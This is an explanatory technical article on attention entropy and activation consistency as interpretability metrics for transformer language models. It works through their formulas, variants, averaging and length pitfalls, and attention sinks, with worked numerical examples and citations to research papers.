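# Attention entropy and activation consistency as interpretability metrics for transformer models

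## What do the two metrics measure inside a transformer?

Researchers compute attention entropy and activation consistency from the internal values of a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. Attention entropy measures how widely an attention head, one part of the network, spreads its weight over the words it can draw on. Activation consistency measures how similar the network's internal vectors are when researchers repeat a computation or the whole training. Both metrics belong to interpretability, the effort to understand what neural networks learn and why they produce their outputs.

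Interpretability work is necessary because people specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out. Nobody can look up in the code why a model finished a sentence one way and not another. Researchers can inspect every intermediate number, but it is hard to know which ones matter. Following a short sentence through one layer is the easiest way to see what the two metrics measure and what they leave out.

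### One sentence through one layer

Given the unfinished sentence "Rome is in", a language model should continue with "Italy". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (here "Rome", "is" and "in"). For each token it looks up a vector, a list of several thousand numbers in a large model. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream at that token's position, and every layer adds its output to the stream. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) describes layers as "reading" from the stream, which means multiplying the vector by a learned matrix, and "writing" to it, which means adding a result back.

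Attention, the first half of a layer, is the part that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine which positions each position draws information from, and the values contain that information.

To update the position of "in", a head takes the dot product of the query at "in" with the key of each visible token and divides by the square root of the vectors' length, $d$. (In models that generate text, a position sees only itself and what came before. "In" stands last, so it sees all three tokens.) Suppose the resulting scores are 2.08 for "Rome" and 0 for each of the other two. A function named softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

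$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{n} \exp(q_i \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $i$ is the position being updated and $j$ is the token it attends to. The exponentials are about 8, 1 and 1, so the weights are about 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Attention weights are never negative and always sum to 1.

The head now multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds up the results, $o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. Another learned matrix maps this sum to the size of the residual stream, and the layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the vector at "in". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) merges the value and output matrices into one, which shows that a head does two separable jobs: its query and key matrices determine the weights, and its value and output matrices determine the vectors that the weights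 multiply.

The second half of the layer is a feedforward network, or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately and also adds its result to the stream. The vector at each position after the layer finishes is called the hidden state, and the next layer takes it as input. Researchers also use the broader term "activation" for any vector the model computes. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at "in" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and another softmax turns those scores into probabilities. If the model predicts well, "Italy" has one of the highest probabilities.

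### Where the two numbers come from

Attention entropy is computed only from the row of attention weights, here 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. It applies Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory of how uncertain the outcome of a random draw is. If the weights were the probabilities of drawing each of the three tokens, "Rome" would be the likely outcome but not a certain one. The formula is $H = -\sum_j \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$, which gives 0.64 for this row. The entropy would be 0 if all the weight were on "Rome", and $\ln 3$, about 1.10, if each token had a third of the weight, which is the maximum for three tokens. Entropy is therefore low when attention is concentrated and high when it is diffuse.

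Each position in a text has such a row, and averaging the entropy over many rows gives one number per head. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) computed these averages over 1,000 Wikipedia passages for BERT, an early language model from Google. The base version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so this gave 144 averages. Other researchers scale or average the entropy differently, or use a related formula.

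Activation consistency comes from further along, usually from the hidden states. A researcher records them in one run, records them again in another, and asks how alike the two sets are. The common yardstick is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine of two vectors equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1, although the second is twice as long.

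*When Shallow Wins* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) measures activation consistency one layer at a time. They run a model twice on the same maths problem, join a layer's activations for all tokens into one long vector per run, and take the cosine between the two vectors. They then combine the cosines from all layers into a score for the problem. The second run can also be a freshly sampled answer or come from a second model trained from scratch, but the cosine then measures something different.

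Neither metric measures what a particular value vector contributes to the output. Attention entropy is calculated from the attention weights before they are applied to the value vectors. Suppose the value vector of "Rome" has length 1 and that of "is" has length 20. "Rome" then adds a vector of length 0.8 to the head's sum and "is" adds one of length 2, though "Rome" has eight times the weight. The entropy is 0.64 regardless of the lengths. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) does a similar calculation and reports that in the language model GPT-2, tokens with little attention can have much longer value vectors.

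Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, argued that analyses based on attention weights alone ignore the size of the vectors being weighted. Direction matters too, since a value vector that points against the rest of the sum cancels part of it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured each token's contribution in the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B, taking both size and direction into account. Attention weight alone accounted for 5.5% of the variance in contributions. The figure rose to 45% when they excluded the first token of each text, which tends to receive a lot of attention whatever it is. The weights are therefore informative for ordinary tokens, but they leave more than half of the variance in contributions unexplained. Entropy is calculated from those weights, so it cannot recover the missing information.

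The hidden state includes the contribution of the value vectors, but the layer has added it to everything else in the residual stream. The cosine similarity between two hidden states compares these totals. If a head adds the same useless vector in both runs, it raises the similarity just as a useful vector would.

The cosine also discards vector length, which can carry useful information. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) measured how far hidden states move from token to token and from layer to layer, and used this to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. On the Qwen3 family of reasoning models, replacing distance with cosine made the score much worse, sometimes worse than guessing. But on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine versions could match or beat the original.

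A high cosine similarity may also simply reflect formatting. *Right Makes Might* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 1,000 maths prompts from a small Qwen3 model and compared the last-layer hidden states in pairs. Just before the marker that opens the final answer, pairs of correct solutions had more similar hidden states than other pairs. Slightly later, where the answer itself begins, nearly all pairs had a cosine close to 1, whether or not the solutions were correct, which the paper attributes to formatting.

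### Description, prediction and mechanism

"This head puts 80% of its weight on 'Rome'" describes what happens inside the model. Even if it is accurate, we can't tell from it whether that weighting affected the output.

A predictor is a score used to estimate something else, typically whether an answer is correct. It is usually evaluated by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the score ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five sets of questions for a close relative of attention entropy, averaged over all of a model's heads. That is well above chance, but it still leaves about a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order. A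 predictor can be useful without being part of the cause of what it predicts.

Interpretability researchers use the word mechanism only for a causal account of which components compute what and how that produces the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require such an explanation to identify the causal processes behind a phenomenon, not just a statistical correlation. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), states the other conditions: the explanation must be about the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, and make falsifiable predictions.

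The best-known example is how a language model continues a repeated sequence: given A B C A B, it tends to continue with C. Barez and colleagues recount how this works in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about B. At the second B, a head in the second layer matches that information and puts its weight on C. This explanation identifies the parts and what passes between them, and it implies that removing either head should disrupt the continuation. Attention entropy could not have provided this explanation because it doesn't distinguish the two heads' different jobs. When they work as described, both put most of their weight on a single token, so both have low entropy.

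Researchers test an account like this by intervening in the computation. Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with zeros or an average, to see what changes. If the behaviour collapses, the component was necessary for it under those conditions. Activation patching copies an activation from one input's computation into another's to test whether it causes a difference in output. Ferrando and colleagues give an example using the sentence from above. When the output of one feedforward network is taken from the model's processing of "Paris is in" and inserted while it processes "Rome is in", the prediction changes from "Italy" to "France".

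Computing entropy or cosine similarity does not alter the model's activity. For this reason, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats the analysis of attention weights as a source of hypotheses, which ablation or a similar method must then confirm. In their survey, Barez and colleagues similarly judge that entropy and related information-theoretic measures do not directly establish causal mechanisms.

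### Why researchers want such numbers

Much of the appeal of these metrics is that they require little computation. The softmax already produces the attention weights needed to calculate entropy, so Ostmeier and colleagues could add their score to a model with less than 1% more computation. They needed no second answer, no access to the training data and, for the simplest version, no labeled examples. Ablating BERT's heads one by one would take 144 additional runs per input, and testing the connections between components takes many more. Activation consistency requires more computation than entropy because it needs at least a second run, but it also needs no labels. Labels are necessary only to measure how well either metric predicts correctness. Both metrics require access to the model's internals, so people outside the company that owns a commercial model usually can't use them on it.

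The metrics are also appealing because they are compact. An attention head produces a weight for every pair of visible tokens in every text, far more than a person can look through. One number per head or layer fits in a chart, and a researcher can follow it through training or compare it between models.

Their compactness also makes these numbers easy to over-interpret. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer that works on tables of data, uses entropy more carefully. In one head, the points of lowest attention entropy lined up with the points where activation patching changed the output most. The study treats this match as one of several converging signals and does not locate computation by entropy alone, since patching provided the causal evidence. Often researchers compute only the entropy or the cosine similarity, which leaves open how much such a number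 can show about how the model arrived at its output.

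## How is attention entropy calculated?

For a row of attention weights $a_1, \dots, a_N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens the head can draw on at that position, attention entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j \log a_j$$

Suppose a head puts 0.7 of its weight on one token and 0.1 on each of three others. With natural logarithms, the large weight contributes $-0.7 \ln 0.7$, or 0.25, and each small weight contributes 0.23. The total is 0.94 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms would give 1.36 bits. A token with zero weight contributes nothing, but the logarithm of zero is undefined, so programmers often add a tiny constant such as $10^{-12}$ inside the logarithm.

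The entropy ranges from 0 to $\log N$, the value for an even spread. No row can exceed $\log N$ because $H$ is the average of $\log(1/a_j)$, weighted by $a_j$, and the logarithm is concave. $H$ is therefore at most the logarithm of the weighted average of $1/a_j$, and that average is $\sum_j a_j \cdot (1/a_j) = N$. For four tokens the maximum is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats.

$\exp(H)$ is easier to picture than an entropy in nats. It is the effective number of tokens attended to, meaning that a head spreading its weight evenly over that many tokens would have the same entropy. For the example row, an entropy of 0.94 nats gives $\exp(H) \approx 2.6$.

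Attention entropy does not depend on which tokens receive the weight. A head that puts 0.7 on the previous word has the same entropy as one that puts 0.7 on a word 500 tokens back, if the other weights match. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026), a study of transformers that process an image as a grid of patches, therefore measures distance and entropy separately. A head can attend only to nearby patches and still spread its weight evenly over them.

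### Variants of the formula

Normalised attention entropy is $H$ divided by $\log N$, which puts every row on a scale from 0 to 1. The example row scores 0.68. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* normalises entropy because the heads had 4 blocks of features to attend to in one dataset and 35 in the other, so the maximum entropy was 2.6 times as high in the second. However, a normalised value no longer corresponds to a fixed number of tokens. A score of 0.68 means an effective number of 2.6 when 4 tokens are visible, and about 110 when 1,000 are.

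*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines two further versions. Top-k entropy keeps only the $k$ largest weights, rescales them to sum to 1 and takes the entropy of the result. With $k = 2$, the example row becomes (0.875, 0.125), which has an entropy of 0.38. This removes the many tiny weights that can together add a lot of entropy in a long text. Fixed-position entropy instead keeps the first $K$ positions, whatever their weights, and rescales those. Li and colleagues set $K$ to 256, so every row beyond that point has the same number of entries. Late in a long text, however, the calculation leaves out all the recent tokens, which may have most of the weight.

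Rényi entropy replaces the formula itself with a family of formulas:

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log \sum_j a_j^{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes Shannon entropy, and a higher $\alpha$ gives the largest weights more influence. Ostmeier and colleagues use $\alpha = 2$, which simplifies the formula to $H_2 = -\log \sum_j a_j^2$. The sum of squares is the probability that two independent draws from the row pick the same token. In the example, the sum is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, so $H_2$ is 0.65 nats and the effective number is 1/0.52, or 1.9.

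These versions can rank two rows differently by concentration. The table compares the example row with a row in which one token has half the weight and 1,000 others share the rest equally. The second row is an idealised case of a pattern that often occurs, in which the first token of a text receives a large share of the weight.

| Measure | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 on one token, 0.5 shared by 1,000 |
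|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy (nats) | 0.94 | 4.15 |
| Effective number, $\exp(H)$ | 2.6 | 63 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Top-2 entropy (nats) | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Rényi-2 entropy (nats) | 0.65 | 1.39 |
| Effective number, $\exp(H_2)$ | 1.9 | 4.0 |

The second row is more diffuse by Shannon and Rényi-2 entropy but more concentrated by the other two measures. Its effective number of 63 is misleading if taken literally, because no group of 63 tokens has a special role in the row.

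### Entropy and the softmax Jacobian

Rényi-2 entropy has an exact relation to how easily the attention weights change. The softmax turns scores $x_1, \dots, x_N$ into weights $a_i = e^{x_i}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of all the exponentials. Its Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every weight with respect to every score. For a token's own score, the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_i} = \frac{e^{x_i} Z - e^{x_i} e^{x_i}}{Z^2} = a_i - a_i^2$$

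For another token's score the derivative is $-a_i a_j$: raising one score takes weight away from everything else. The trace of the matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which are the derivatives with respect to a token's own score. Since the weights sum to 1,

$$\mathrm{tr}(J) = \sum_i (a_i - a_i^2) = 1 - \sum_i a_i^2 = 1 - \exp(-H_2)$$

For the example row, the diagonal entries are 0.21, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.09, and the trace is 0.48. Because the top token's entry is 0.21, raising its score by 0.1 raises its weight by about 0.02, from 0.70 to 0.72. The trace is 0 when one token has all the weight and $1 - 1/N$ when the weight is uniform.

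Ostmeier and colleagues interpret a low trace as a sign that training has settled a head's attention pattern, and they use the trace to predict whether an answer is correct. The identity doesn't establish this interpretation because, as they acknowledge, the size of a real training update also depends on the gradient that reaches the head, which the trace leaves out.

The trace also levels off as attention spreads over more tokens, while Shannon entropy keeps rising. The trace is 0.99 for a row spread evenly over 100 tokens and 0.999 for one spread over 1,000, but the Shannon entropy of the second row is 2.3 nats higher. This affects comparisons between heads because Ostmeier and colleagues average the trace over tokens, not $H_2$. The two measures always rank single rows in the same order, but their averages can rank heads differently. For example, a head with one row focused on a single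 token and another spread evenly over 100 has a mean $H_2$ of 2.3 and a mean trace of 0.50. A head with two rows, each spread evenly over three tokens, has a lower mean $H_2$ (1.1) but a higher mean trace (0.67).

### The order of averaging

To get a figure for a whole layer or text, researchers have to average over many rows, and the result depends on whether they average before or after calculating entropy. Suppose one head puts all its weight on one token and a second head puts all its weight on another. Each has an entropy of 0, so their mean entropy is 0. If a researcher averages the weights first, the combined row is (0.5, 0.5), and its entropy is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats.

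Averaging the heads' attention weights before computing entropy gives a value at least as high as averaging the heads' entropies, because entropy is concave. The difference between the two values is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the heads' attention rows differ from one another. For $n$ heads it can be as large as $\log n$, which is 3.5 nats for the language model Qwen3-8B, with 32 heads per layer.

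Papers from 2026 differ on whether they average over heads before or after calculating entropy. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) calculate the entropy of each head's row and then average over heads in *The Side Effects of Being Smart*, which compares safe and unsafe answers from models that accept several images at once. Li and colleagues average the weights of all heads in a layer first, as do Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*. Sakai and colleagues use entropy to choose an earlier layer, then contrast its predictions with the last layer's to make the model's answers more factual.

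One of their methods picks the layer with the lowest entropy, and the order of averaging and computing entropy could change which layer it picks. Suppose one layer contains the two heads above, each putting all its weight on a different token. In a second layer, both heads put 0.8 on one token and 0.2 on another, which gives an entropy of 0.50 in either order. The second layer has the lower entropy if the weights are averaged first (0.50 against 0.69), but the first layer does if the entropies are averaged (0 against 0.50).

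*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* calls it incorrect to average attention weights over samples before taking the entropy. That is true for this study because the researchers wanted to know how concentrated a head is on a typical sample, and averaging first would make a head that focuses on something different in each sample look diffuse. Averaging over heads first is reasonable for measuring how widely a whole layer draws on the text, but the result doesn't measure how focused individual heads are. In Li and colleagues' data, a token's high entropy could come from 32 diffuse heads or from 32 focused heads that attend to different places.

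There are also several ways to combine the token values into one value for the whole answer. Ostmeier and colleagues compared the mean, maximum and minimum over tokens as input for a classifier that predicts whether the answer is correct. On medical multiple-choice questions with Qwen3-8B, the mean gave an AUROC of 0.95, the maximum 0.87 and the minimum 0.73. On trivia questions with the same model, all three gave 0.92.

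### Text length and causal masking

In a text-generating model, causal masking lets each position attend only to itself and the tokens before it. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, describes the usual method: before the softmax, the program sets the scores of all later tokens to a very large negative number, such as $-10^{10}$, so that their weights are zero. Later rows therefore include more tokens and have a higher maximum entropy. The first position attends only to itself, so its entropy is always 0. The maximum is 2.3 nats at the 10th position, 4.6 at the 100th and 6.9 at the 1,000th.

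As a result, raw entropy tends to rise with position even if the head scores every token as before. The example row comes from exponentiated scores of 7, 1, 1 and 1. If 96 more tokens with an exponentiated score of 1 become visible, the top token's weight falls from 0.7 to 0.07 and the entropy rises from 0.94 to 4.5 nats. The head would need a larger gap between its scores to stay equally focused, so the size of the scores sets a lower bound on entropy.

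Dividing each row's entropy by the logarithm of the number of tokens visible at that position makes rows of different lengths comparable. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) does this to compare GPT-2 models trained on the same text in three different token orders, and finds that their entropies differ in the earlier layers but tend to converge in the later ones. Each row has to be divided before averaging. Averaging the raw entropies over a 20-token text and then dividing by $\ln 20$ gives a head with perfectly uniform attention a score of 0.71 instead of 1. The first position has to be left out because its normalised entropy would be 0 divided by 0.

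Normalising corrects for the rising maximum, but the result still depends on length. In the example with 96 extra tokens, the normalised entropy also rises, from 0.68 to 0.98. For a head that always splits its weight equally between two tokens, it falls from 0.50 with 4 visible tokens to 0.10 with 1,000. The effective number $\exp(H)$ stays at 2, so the raw entropy describes such a head better.

In a study by Li and colleagues, the choice between raw and normalised entropy reversed a finding. They were studying reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own answers and receives a reward when they are correct. In each answer, they compared the 20% of tokens with the lowest attention entropy to the 20% with the highest, to see which group attended to more distant parts of the text. The low-entropy tokens attended slightly farther away when entropy was normalised, but the high-entropy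 tokens attended clearly farther away when raw entropy was used.

This is partly because raw entropy tends to be higher late in an answer, where there is also more distant text to attend to. The gap shrank when Li and colleagues used only the first 512 tokens of each answer. In every variant, a given share of attention was spread over fewer positions for low-entropy tokens. They conclude that attention entropy measures concentration and should not be used as a proxy for distance.

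A study that uses raw entropy can at least check whether its groups differ in length. Chen and colleagues found lower entropy in unsafe answers than in safe ones when the prompt contained several images. They excluded answers shorter than 1,000 characters and compared the average lengths of the rest. For GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, these were almost identical, at 2,480 tokens for safe answers and 2,487 for unsafe ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, safe answers averaged 811 tokens and unsafe ones 639. This difference would raise the entropy of the safe answers, but not by much, because the maximum entropies at the end of answers of these lengths differ by at most $\ln(811/639)$, or 0.24 nats, and by less once the visible tokens include the prompt and images.

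### A formula that adds up the rows

Length has a much stronger effect if a study adds up the entropies of all positions instead of averaging them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Neural Activation Patterns Across Language Model Architectures*, measured attention entropy in six models on twelve kinds of task, with two prompts for each. Written in terms of row entropies, their formula is

$$\frac{1}{LM} \sum_{l,m} \sum_{i} H_i^{(l,m)}$$

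Here $L$ is the number of layers, $M$ is the number of heads in each layer, and $H_i^{(l,m)}$ is the entropy of the row of weights that head $m$ in layer $l$ uses to update position $i$. The formula sums over every position $i$ but divides only by the number of layers and heads, so it gives the total entropy of all rows in a head, averaged over heads.

The published values can't be averages over rows. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so the entropy of any row is at most $\ln 512$, or about 6.2 nats, but the published value for BERT is 125.58.

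The formula's result depends on prompt length as well as on how focused the heads are. With uniform attention and no causal mask, it gives $N \ln N$, which is 23 for a 10-token prompt and 60 for a 20-token prompt, so doubling the length multiplies the result by 2.6. The paper reports the highest entropy for mathematical prompts (195.66, averaged over the models) and the lowest for scientific explanations (47.03), and treats this as confirmation that mathematics is computationally complex. However, its sample prompts differ in length. One mathematical prompt is "If a train travels 60 mph for 2.5 hours, how far?" and one scientific prompt is "Explain photosynthesis."

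The comparison between architectures has a similar problem. BERT, which has no causal mask, has a figure 1.6 times the average of the five generative models (77.47). With uniform attention over 20 tokens, the formula gives 60 without a mask and 42 with one, so masking alone would produce a ratio of 1.4.

Even the printed formula does not fully explain the reported values. The train question has fewer than 20 tokens, so its total could not exceed 60, yet BERT's figure for mathematical prompts is 217. Either the prompts were longer than the samples in the paper, some of which are abbreviated, or the code calculated something else. The values are not evidence that mathematics requires broader attention until someone recalculates them per row and corrects for length.

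### Other quantities called entropy

Several other measures apply the same formula to different numbers. The most common is next-token entropy, which uses the probabilities a model assigns to all the words and word pieces it could produce next. It measures uncertainty about the output, whereas attention entropy measures how widely attention weight is spread over the input. Li and colleagues compared the two on 97,995 tokens and found a weak negative correlation of −0.19. Words such as "Maybe" and "Wait" often had high next-token entropy but concentrated attention, while "divide" and "minus" often showed the reverse.

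In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026) calculated a next-token entropy for every layer. They converted the residual stream after each layer into next-token probabilities with the model's own output matrix, a technique called the logit lens. The resulting entropies indicate how the set of likely next tokens grows and shrinks from layer to layer. To check this, they counted how many tokens it takes to cover 60% of the probability at each layer. In four models, changes in this count had a rank correlation of 0.74 to 0.88 with changes in entropy.

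The series looked similar within a model family and different between families. In GPT models, prediction entropy started high and gradually fell, while in Llama models it started low, rose and stayed high through a long middle stretch, then fell at the end. The calculation doesn't use attention weights directly, so a high value in layer 10 doesn't mean that the heads there attend broadly. The maximum value is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, however long the text is.

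Sahoo and colleagues use the name "activation entropy" for a different measure. They collect the individual numbers in a layer's activations, sample 10,000 if there are more, and rescale them so that the smallest is 0 and the largest about 1. They then sort the numbers into 50 bins of equal width, take the entropy of the bin shares in bits and divide by $\log_2 50$. The result was 0.090 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math and 0.169 for the 1.5-billion version. They interpret the difference as a sign of more diffuse representations in the smaller model. The measure is sensitive to outliers. If one number is 100 times as large as any other, the rescaling can put all the others in a single bin, which brings the entropy close to 0.

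### What a study needs to report

For others to reproduce its attention entropy values, a study should give the exact formula, including the base of the logarithm, any constant inside it and the values of $\alpha$, $k$ or $K$ if they apply. It should also list the model version, layers, heads and texts used, and specify whether the rows come from the prompt, the answer or both.

A description of the calculation should also specify which tokens counted as visible. The first token and separator tokens can receive much of the attention weight, so it matters whether the researchers kept them and, if not, whether they rescaled the remaining weights. The same goes for padding, the dummy tokens that bring all texts in a batch to the same length. Ostmeier and colleagues mask both the rows and the columns for padding.

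A study that reports average entropy has to state the order in which it averaged over heads, positions and texts. Pooling all positions makes a 1,000-token text count ten times as much as a 100-token text, while averaging within each text first gives them equal weight. If the study normalises entropy, it has to state the divisor and when it was applied. It should report text lengths even if it normalises, and break them down by group if it compares groups. Most of this fits into one sentence, for example: "Shannon entropy in nats for each head at each answer token, over all visible tokens including the first, divided by the log of their number, then averaged over tokens, heads and texts in that order."

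## What do heads with focused or broad attention do?

A head with broad attention usually mixes a little information from every token it can attend to. A head with focused attention may perform a specific task, such as linking a verb to its object, or it may do almost nothing, and its entropy can be the same in both cases.

Clark and colleagues found all of these in BERT. Each of their 1,000 Wikipedia passages contained two consecutive paragraphs, at most 128 tokens in total, with a classification token (CLS) at the start and a separator token (SEP) after each paragraph. The heads with the highest entropy were mostly in the lower layers and typically put no more than 10% of their weight on any one word, which implies an entropy of at least ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Such a head outputs roughly an average of all the value vectors. Like a bag of words, this average reflects which words the passage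 contains but not how they relate to one another.

In the last layer, attention from the classification token was also broad, with an entropy of 3.89 nats. The maximum for 128 tokens is 4.85 nats, so the normalised entropy is at least 0.80, and the effective number of tokens is about 49. This makes sense because in training, BERT had to judge from the classification token's final vector whether the second paragraph followed the first, which requires information from the whole input.

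Some focused heads had functions that are easy to identify. Four put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next token. Others followed grammatical relations. In one layer 8 head, direct objects attended most to their verbs 86.8% of the time. The best fixed rule, always guessing the word two places to the left, was right 40.0% of the time.

However, over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator tokens. Each would get less than 1% if attention were spread evenly over a passage of 128 tokens. Clark and colleagues suspected that attention to the separator is a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing, partly because words that were not nouns mostly attended to the separator in the direct-object head. The separator might instead collect a summary of the passage for other heads to use, but then its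 own attention should be broad, and over 90% of it went to the two separators.

To test this, they calculated how much a small change in each attention weight would change BERT's training loss. From layer 5 onwards, these gradients were very small for attention to the separator. This supports the no-op explanation, although gradients only measure the effect of small changes and could miss the effect of removing the attention altogether.

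### How attention sinks arise

Models that generate text show a similar pattern, usually at the first token. Researchers call a token an attention sink if it receives much of the attention whatever its content. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured the share of heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that put more than 80% of their weight on the first token on average. It was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% in the one with 70 billion and 78% in the one with 405 billion. A row with 80% of its weight on one of 1,000 tokens has an entropy of at most 1.9 nats, out of a possible 6.9. Most heads in the larger models therefore have low entropy because of the sink.

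*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so in each layer attention applies the same linear transformation to its vector whatever the prompt. This moves the vector towards a direction that a feedforward network in an early layer amplifies enormously, producing huge values in a few coordinates. These values persist in the residual stream until a late layer cancels them. In seven models, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced such values when placed first, but they rarely did so in later positions.

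Before each attention step, these models rescale every vector to a standard length. A few huge coordinates dominate the first token's vector, so after rescaling it is nearly the same whichever token comes first, and its key is nearly constant too. A head becomes a sink head if its queries match this constant key better than they match ordinary keys, which gives the first token a high score by default. Periods and newlines can become sinks in a similar way, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

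*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, the attention weight on the first token and the length of that token's vector both jump around layer 2, and interprets this as a sign that the long vector triggers the sink. Sun and colleagues found that sinks can also form without the long vector. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and changed only the rescaling. With one variant, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 92, but the share of sink heads fell only from 46% to 42%.

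### A head with 95% of its weight on a sink

Suppose a head attends over six tokens and puts 0.95 of its weight on a sink and 0.01 on each of the other five. The entropy is 0.28 nats out of a maximum of 1.79, and the effective number of tokens is 1.3, so the head counts as very focused under any version of attention entropy.

Now suppose the sink's value vector has a length of 0.02 and the others have a length of 1. The sink adds a vector of length 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 to the head's output, and each of the five other tokens adds one of length 0.01. Even if all six vectors point the same way, the output is only 0.069 long. If the head instead put 0.95 on an ordinary token and 0.01 on everything else, the output would have a length of at least 0.91. The entropy would be the same, but the head would add at least 13 times as much to the residual stream.

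A head that concentrates on one token and adds almost nothing must have a short value vector there. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove this with a simple bound. If the sink has at least $1-\epsilon$ of the weight, the output is no longer than $\delta$ and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, then

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

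where $v_s$ is the sink's value vector. The other tokens share at most $\epsilon$ of the weight, so together they can cancel at most a length of $\epsilon V_{\max}$. In the example, $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and $\delta$ is 0.069, so the sink's value vector can't be longer than 0.125.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* introduced norm-based analysis to take these lengths into account. For each token $j$ the method computes

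$$\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|, \qquad f(x_j) = (x_j W^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the token's input vector, $W^V$ and $b^V$ produce the value vector, and $W^O$ maps it to the size of the residual stream. The double bars stand for the norm, so the method measures the length of the vector that a token adds to the residual stream through this head.

If the lengths in the example are measured after both matrices are applied, the six norms are 0.019 for the sink and 0.01 for each other token. The sink has 95% of the weight but only 28% of the summed norms. The entropy of the six shares is 1.75 nats, close to the maximum, so a head that looked extremely focused now looks diffuse. But the shares alone would also mislead. A researcher has to look at the norms themselves to see that the head contributes very little in total.

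*Attention is Not Only a Weight* applied the method to BERT, using nearly the same Wikipedia passages as Clark and colleagues, and found that the separator's large share of attention mostly disappeared. The separator's weight and the length of its transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the vector tended to be short where the weight was high. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was only −0.06. The separator's small contributions support the no-op explanation more directly than the gradients do, because they show how a head can attend to the separator but take little information from it.

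In the norm-based analysis, common words also had shorter transformed vectors than rare ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and rarity), while attention weight was almost unrelated to how common a word was (0.06). BERT thus discounts common words through their value vectors. However, the analysis leaves out the direction of the vectors.

### What sinks are for

Softmax weights have to sum to 1, so a head cannot give every token a weight of zero when it has nothing useful to add. It can instead put most of its weight on a sink with a short value vector, which adds little to its output. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that a sink is necessary for one simple task, in which the model has to output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token and a vector of zeros everywhere else. In a model with a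 single attention layer, the weight on the first token has to approach 1 at every position except the trigger as the error approaches zero.

The proof is by contradiction. If the head left a fixed share of its weight on ordinary tokens, their value vectors would have to be tiny for the output to stay near zero. But then the head could not reproduce those tokens at the trigger, where it has to output their average. Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task without a sink. It uses ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and does not force the weights to sum to 1. For models with several layers, the theorem only guarantees a sink in at least one layer and at some position.

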